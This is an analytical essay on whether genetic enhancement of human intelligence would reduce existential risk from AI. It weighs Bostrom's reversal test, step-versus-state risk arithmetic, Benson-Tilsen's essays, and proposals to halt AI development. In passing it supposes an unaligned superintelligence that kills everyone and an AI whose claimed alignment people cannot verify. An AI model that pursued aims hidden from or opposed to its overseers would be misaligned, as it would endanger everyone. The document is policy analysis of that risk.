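Enhancement is worth its dangers if it helps humanity prepare for the riskiest steps ahead more than it hurts that preparation by making those steps come sooner. That is more likely for a problem that can be solved by hard thinking, such as AI alignment, than for one that people learn to handle mainly through experience, such as avoiding war. But AI is advancing so fast that genetic enhancement will probably come too late to help with alignment, unless governments first stop AI development or slow it down by decades.

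### Would less intelligence be better?

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose asking people who think that raising intelligence would be bad overall whether lowering it would be good. Most would say no, so they have to believe that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it. Only a few of the many possible levels can be peaks of this kind, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were among them. Bostrom and Ord don't rule that out, but they think anyone who believes it should give a reason. If someone can't, they suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

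Status quo bias is well documented. In one survey, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had a reliable supply, about 60% chose to keep it, and under 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of the customers with that less reliable service, 58% chose to keep it, and under 6% chose the more reliable one.

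Bostrom and Ord also offer a thought experiment for people who worry about the harm change itself could do. Suppose a chemical gets into the water and slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors use gene therapy to exactly offset the loss. Years later the chemical starts to disappear. People will become more intelligent than before the accident unless someone puts the chemical back. Hardly anyone would want to do that, yet leaving it out has the same result as enhancing a population that was never poisoned.

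*HIA and X-risk part 1* applies the test to the danger from AI. It argues that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest, so raising it would probably help. Benson-Tilsen adds that this isn't really a proof.

The best answer to the test is that society has adapted to the present level of intelligence, so it would be no coincidence if that level were the safest for now. Courts, exams, tax rules and safety inspections all assume people of roughly today's ability. If everyone became perfectly truthful overnight, the world might end up better, but diplomacy and the law would malfunction at first because they allow for some lying. Benson-Tilsen similarly argues in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that a fast change could disrupt whatever ability society now has to regulate dangerous technology.

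This is a good reason to raise intelligence slowly, but not to rule it out. If each generation gained 5 IQ points, institutions would have about 25 years to adjust to each gain, but they would have much more trouble if the first generation gained 50. Bostrom and Ord accept that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum.

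A pessimist can also explain why changing human intelligence in either direction would be dangerous. Less intelligent people would be less able to guard existing nuclear weapons, and more intelligent people would invent new weapons. This reasoning is reasonable, but it also counts against better schools and more scientists, and few pessimists want worse schools or fewer scientists.

The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from how little anyone knows about the effects. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained relatives of early humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe couldn't have foreseen medicine, music or novels, so Bostrom and Ord count unknown effects as a point in favour of enhancement. Benson-Tilsen lists an argument against it, that most large changes to something that works make it worse. The tribe example relies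 on hindsight, since nobody could tell the story if the tribe's descendants had destroyed themselves.

### Dangers that build up and dangers of a single step

The reversal test can expose a bias, but it can't measure how large a danger is. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a way to estimate the size by separating state risk, which builds up over time, from step risk, which comes with a transition. An asteroid impact is a state risk, since one is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 (EA Forum, *State vs. step risk*). Bostrom compares step risk to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

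If *r* is the yearly risk, *t* the number of years until a transition that ends the yearly risk, and *s* the risk of the transition itself, then:

chance of survival = (1 − *r*)ᵗ × (1 − *s*)

In the earlier example, with a yearly risk of 0.2% and a 10% transition risk after 50 years, the chance of survival was 81%. If enhancement brought the transition forward to 30 years from now, the chance of surviving the wait would rise from 90.5% to 94.2%. The earlier transition would improve the overall chance of survival only if its own risk stayed below about 13.5%. The table shows the break-even risk for other dates.

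| Years until the transition | Chance of surviving the wait | Transition risk that gives 81% survival overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 98.0% | 16.9% |
| 30 | 94.2% | 13.5% |
| 50 | 90.5% | 10% |
| 70 | 86.9% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 81.9% | 0.5% |

On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the transition's risk by more than about 0.18 percentage points.

Enhancement would probably change all three numbers. Suppose it brings the transition forward to 30 years but also doubles the yearly risk to 0.4%, because more people can build weapons. The world is then better off only if the transition's risk is below 8.2%, so enhancement has to make the transition safer. If more able researchers cut the transition's risk to 5%, the chance of survival is 84%.

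*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) draws a similar conclusion about AI. Delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all other dangers combined, and to raise it if that danger is comparatively low.

Bostrom thought in 2014 that the yearly existential risk was low enough for a ten-year delay to add very little risk. On that view, the speed of progress matters mainly because it affects how well prepared humanity is when it reaches a dangerous step. If enhancement sped up everything equally, the same events would happen sooner in the same order, and the overall danger would not change. Whether enhancement makes humanity safer therefore depends on whether it speeds up preparation more than it speeds up the danger.

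Bostrom imagines a future weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of ending civilization. Humanity's best hope would be to learn to avoid war before anyone invented the weapon. Nations learn that slowly, often from terrible experience, so greater intelligence might speed up the weapon's invention without helping them learn to avoid war any sooner.

He thought alignment was different, because people can't practise on a superintelligence and have to get it right by foresight. He expected enhancement to help more with alignment than with building AI, because alignment seemed to need rare theoretical ability, while AI builders could make progress by trial and error. He also thought more intelligent people were more likely to see that alignment mattered. Whatever happened before the transition, more able people would be there to handle it. He tentatively concluded that enhancement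 was desirable as far as this risk was concerned.

Both reasons look weaker now than in 2014. Researchers can run alignment experiments on real AI models, so they can rely on trial and error more than Bostrom expected, although Benson-Tilsen doubts that such experiments reveal much about far more capable systems. Many very intelligent people have also heard the arguments about AI risk and work on something else. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's arguments, includes another objection, that enhancement is itself a path to superintelligence. That objection applies much more to a deep merge with AI than to embryo selection.

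The yearly risk may also be higher than Bostrom thought. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book, gives an argument for this from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect roughly 10²² stars but no sign of a civilization spreading among them, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and such a civilization must be extremely hard. If the hard step lies ahead of humanity, something usually destroys civilizations like ours. The cause probably isn't a superintelligence that takes over the galaxy, since astronomers would see that too. *Superintelligence 27* concludes that anyone who accepts this argument should worry more about dangers that come before AI.

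If the yearly risk were 1% instead of 0.2%, making the transition in 30 years would be safer than making it in 50, even if the earlier transition carried a 26% risk and the later one 10%. But the hard step that explains why we see no other civilizations may just as well be the origin of life, which is already behind us. One reader of the guide thinks the known dangers are too small to explain this absence, and takes that as evidence that we have passed the hard step.

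### What enhancement would speed up most

In two essays, Benson-Tilsen tries to settle whether enhancing human intelligence would speed up preparation more than danger. The method suggested in the second is to list the activities that affect the risk from AI, guess how much enhancement would speed up each one, and compare the gains for those that lower the risk with the gains for those that raise it.

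The case for greater intelligence starts from the claim that doing good is harder than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. It also takes less understanding to build an AI that causes harm than one that benefits people. Because good outcomes require more ideas, extra intelligence should help people do good more than it helps them do harm. The difference is largest when people get only one attempt, as Benson-Tilsen believes they do with superintelligence. People who want a safe AI must succeed the first time, while builders of unsafe AI can keep trying until something works.

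Persson and Savulescu began from the same claim and reached the opposite conclusion. The conclusion depends on what people can already do. If they already know how to cause a disaster but not how to prevent it, extra intelligence mostly helps them prevent it. If causing the disaster is also just beyond their ability, as with the weapon that takes an IQ of 145 to build, extra intelligence helps them cause it too. Benson-Tilsen's conclusion fits AI better if present methods are already enough to produce something dangerous.

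*HIA and X-risk part 1* also argues that abundance would reduce the motive to risk building AGI. Companies justify building it by promising cures, longer lives and cheap goods. If millions of geniuses were already delivering these, companies would find it harder to justify the risk to the public. A richer society could also spend more on watching AI research. But the countries now building the most advanced AI are among the richest in history, and their wealth pays for the computers. Abundance might make the public want AGI less without reducing competition between companies.

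Another argument is that greater human intelligence could lower the morale of researchers building AI. They can dismiss warnings from outsiders who know less about AI, but they would find it harder to ignore a large group of people who were clearly more able, understood AI better and almost all thought it too dangerous to build. This could work if those people did agree.

The second essay divides AI research into two kinds. "Red" research uses huge amounts of computing power to scale up methods that already work, while "Blue" research looks for new ideas. Enhancement would directly speed up Blue research the most, because its main obstacle is the difficulty of the ideas. Red research depends less on new ideas, but it has the money and prestige to recruit enhanced people. Governments would struggle to restrain Blue researchers, who need only ordinary computers. A law can restrict Red research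 more easily, since a large data centre is hard to hide.

Regulation would gain less from enhancement. Much of the work is explaining the danger, waiting for politicians to understand it and negotiating between countries, and most of the people involved would be unenhanced adults. If the builders got faster and the regulators didn't, the builders might eventually escape control completely, much as people who share pirated films have kept evading the law.

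Alignment might gain less as well. In ordinary AI research, many people can test different ideas at once, and a new training method often works with many existing systems. Benson-Tilsen thinks progress in alignment more often comes from discovering why an approach can't work. Each researcher has to understand these obstacles before looking for a way around them, so adding people helps less. The work also takes patience and humility, which IQ tests don't measure.

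Speeding up AI development and alignment research equally wouldn't be enough if alignment has further to go. Suppose, using invented numbers, that dangerous AI is 20 years away at the present pace and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If enhancement doubled the speed of both from now on, AI would arrive in 10 years and the solution in 20, which would still be too late. In this example, alignment research would have to speed up more than twice as much as AI development for the solution to come first.

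That could happen if alignment needs much rarer ability than building AI does, as Benson-Tilsen suspects. If everyone gained 10 IQ points, there would be 4 times as many people above 130 but more than 13 times as many above 160. Suppose AI companies mostly need people above 130, alignment needs people above 160, and progress in each field is proportional to the number of such people. Alignment would then speed up about 3.4 times as much as AI and come first. But if high salaries elsewhere halved the share of the most able people who chose alignment, the ratio would drop to 1.7 and alignment would no longer come first. People's choice of work could therefore matter as much as their ability.

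Readers can reject several of Benson-Tilsen's assumptions, with different results:

| Assumption | If it is false |
| --- | --- |
| AGI will kill everyone unless someone has solved alignment | Faster AI research may do more good than harm, which removes much of the case against enhancement and part of the case for it |
| Alignment is extremely difficult | People of present ability may solve it, so enhancement matters less |
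| AGI may still be decades away | Enhanced children will grow up too late to help or to do harm |
| Everyone will have access to enhancement | Its owners could steer enhanced people toward alignment, but they could also keep the power for themselves |

As of late 2026, the assumption about timing is the weakest. One commenter on the second essay expected AGI in 5 to 20 years and strong enhancement in about 50, but admitted that the second figure was a guess. Benson-Tilsen replied that there is quite a substantial chance of having enough time.

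Work on enhancing human intelligence could be justified even if it has only a small chance of helping. Suppose there is a 20% chance that superintelligence comes late enough for enhanced researchers to help, and that they would then cut the risk of it causing extinction from 10% to 5%. The overall risk of extinction would fall by 1 percentage point, about what *New cause area* estimated. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives on average. But if the enhanced people mostly joined AI companies and raised the risk from 10% to 15%, the expected loss would also be 80 million lives.

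### Stopping AI until people are more intelligent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to remove the problem of timing by banning advanced AI worldwide. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, explains how humanity could use the time a ban would provide.

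Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable, but that people can't yet reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right. Alchemists had the same trouble when they thought they were close to turning lead into gold. Experiments usually correct such mistakes eventually, but nobody would survive to learn from a failed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want researchers a step or two smarter than Einstein or von Neumann, who would notice when they were fooling themselves. They point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence.

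Einstein also spent about thirty years looking for a unified theory of physics and never found one that worked. Evidently even a genius can fail to recognize being on the wrong track. In Stanovich's experiments, the more able students were just as biased toward their own side as the less able ones. But those students were far below Einstein's level, and nobody has evidence about people more intelligent than he was.

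Yudkowsky and Soares object to the obvious alternative, having AI solve alignment, because an AI able to do so would already be dangerous and people couldn't check its answer. The Riemann proof supports their second point. People could trust the proof because a computer had checked it, but no program can yet do the same for a claim that an AI's aims match what humanity wants.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhanced people to be much safer than AI because they would have ordinary human brains and emotions. *Superintelligence 27* records the doubt that copied human minds would be safe, since humans often aren't very nice, and the same doubt applies to enhanced people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a group of enhanced researchers might try to seize power. They propose choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution. This plan suits treatments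 for adults better than embryo selection, since nobody can tell if an embryo will be altruistic.

They say none of this can happen alongside a race to build AI. Even people well beyond Einstein's level probably couldn't solve alignment fast enough to win such a race, because they would need years or decades to work after being enhanced. Since strongly enhanced children might not start research until about 2060, a halt to AI development would have to last around 40 years, unless someone found a treatment for adults.

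Such a halt could be worth attempting even if it would probably fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that building superintelligence soon carries a 30% risk of extinction and that other dangers add a 0.2% risk each year. Suppose also that after 40 years enhanced researchers could cut that first risk to 5%. If the halt were certain to hold, humanity's chance of survival would rise from 70% to 88%. If the halt had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 45% chance of lasting 40 years. But if a collapse merely brought back the 30% risk, the chance of survival would still be about 77%.

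The halt would do more harm than good if its collapse pushed the risk above about 42%. That might happen if secret projects rushed to be first, or if chips had kept improving during the halt, so that AI advanced very suddenly once work resumed. Someone who puts the risk of building superintelligence soon at 95%, which is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's view, has less to lose if the halt collapses. On the same assumptions, the unreliable halt would raise the chance of survival from 5% to 42%.

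Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues against waiting so long. He points out that 170,000 people die every day and an aligned superintelligence might cure ageing. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the alternative is never to build superintelligence, building it at once increases their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, which is more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below 33%.

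When Bostrom allows for safety research, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. He favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

His conclusion differs from the earlier arithmetic mainly because the state risk he counts is individual death rather than extinction. People with an average of 40 years left have a 2.5% chance of dying each year, over twelve times the 0.2% extinction risk used above. If superintelligence carries a 10% risk, a year's delay is then worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by about 2.2 percentage points, instead of 0.18.

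Bostrom openly leaves future generations out of this calculation and defers them to later work. His result is therefore only part of an answer, because extinction, unlike ordinary deaths, would also prevent every future life. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

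Enhancing human intelligence could weaken Bostrom's case for hurrying to build superintelligence, even for people who care only about those alive now. If smarter biologists slowed ageing without superintelligence, people would have more years to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain from rushing. This makes Benson-Tilsen's argument about abundance more precise. However, embryos selected today would grow up too late to save many people who are now old.

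In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed a shorter delay, recommending that superintelligence be put off until 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the group wants the United States and China to agree to a slowdown that each can verify, with AI companies publishing almost everything about their work except the models themselves. The plan would give alignment researchers and governments more time. It would do almost nothing for genetic enhancement, because even a child born in 2027 would be only 13 when the delay ended.

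Governments are also far from agreeing to anything like a 40-year halt. It isn't even clear whether the US government got two companies to pause one line of cryptography research in December 2026. A 40-year halt would need many governments to enforce much stricter rules on work they can't easily see. Yudkowsky and Soares say that supporters of a halt needn't agree about enhancement, and can argue about it once the immediate danger has passed.

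### Safe AI first, enhancement afterwards

A strong argument supports the opposite order. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that if two technologies are dangerous, humanity should start with the one that would reduce the danger from the other. An aligned superintelligence could help people handle nanotechnology, but nanotechnology wouldn't make superintelligence safer. Bostrom also listed biomedical enhancement tools among the dangers a superintelligence could reduce. For example, it might predict the side effects of a genetic change before any parents tried it.

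Unlike nanotechnology, enhancement might make AI safer too. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk if it comes first, and an aligned AI then removes any danger from enhancement. Suppose also that putting enhancement first adds a 2% risk of its own and a 25-year wait with a 0.2% risk each year. Enhancement should then come first only if it would cut the risk from AI to below about 3.4%. If AI carries a 50% risk instead, cutting that to 46% is enough. The more dangerous someone thinks AI is, the less enhancement has to reduce that danger to be worth waiting for.

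Superintelligent AI is very likely to come before human enhancement if nobody stops it, but it may not be safe. Bostrom's argument for developing AI first works only if the AI is aligned, because an unaligned one would leave nobody to enhance. If the first superintelligence is safe, parents and governments could wait for the first enhanced children to grow up, and let institutions adapt to each gain before trying a larger one. But they would have lost the chance to have more able people in charge during the arrival of superintelligence, the most dangerous transition.

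Copying a human brain into a computer, the deepest form of merging, might produce smarter human minds before advanced AI arrives, without waiting for children to grow up. A copied mind would start with human values and could run faster than the original. But *Superintelligence 27* notes that ordinary AI could still follow, so copying minds might only add another transition. If copying minds carried an 8% risk, the later move to AI would have to carry less than about 2.2% for the two steps together to be safer than going straight to AI at a 10% risk. Researchers who learned enough about the brain to try copying it might also find out how to build brain-like AI before they succeeded, which would make AI arrive sooner.
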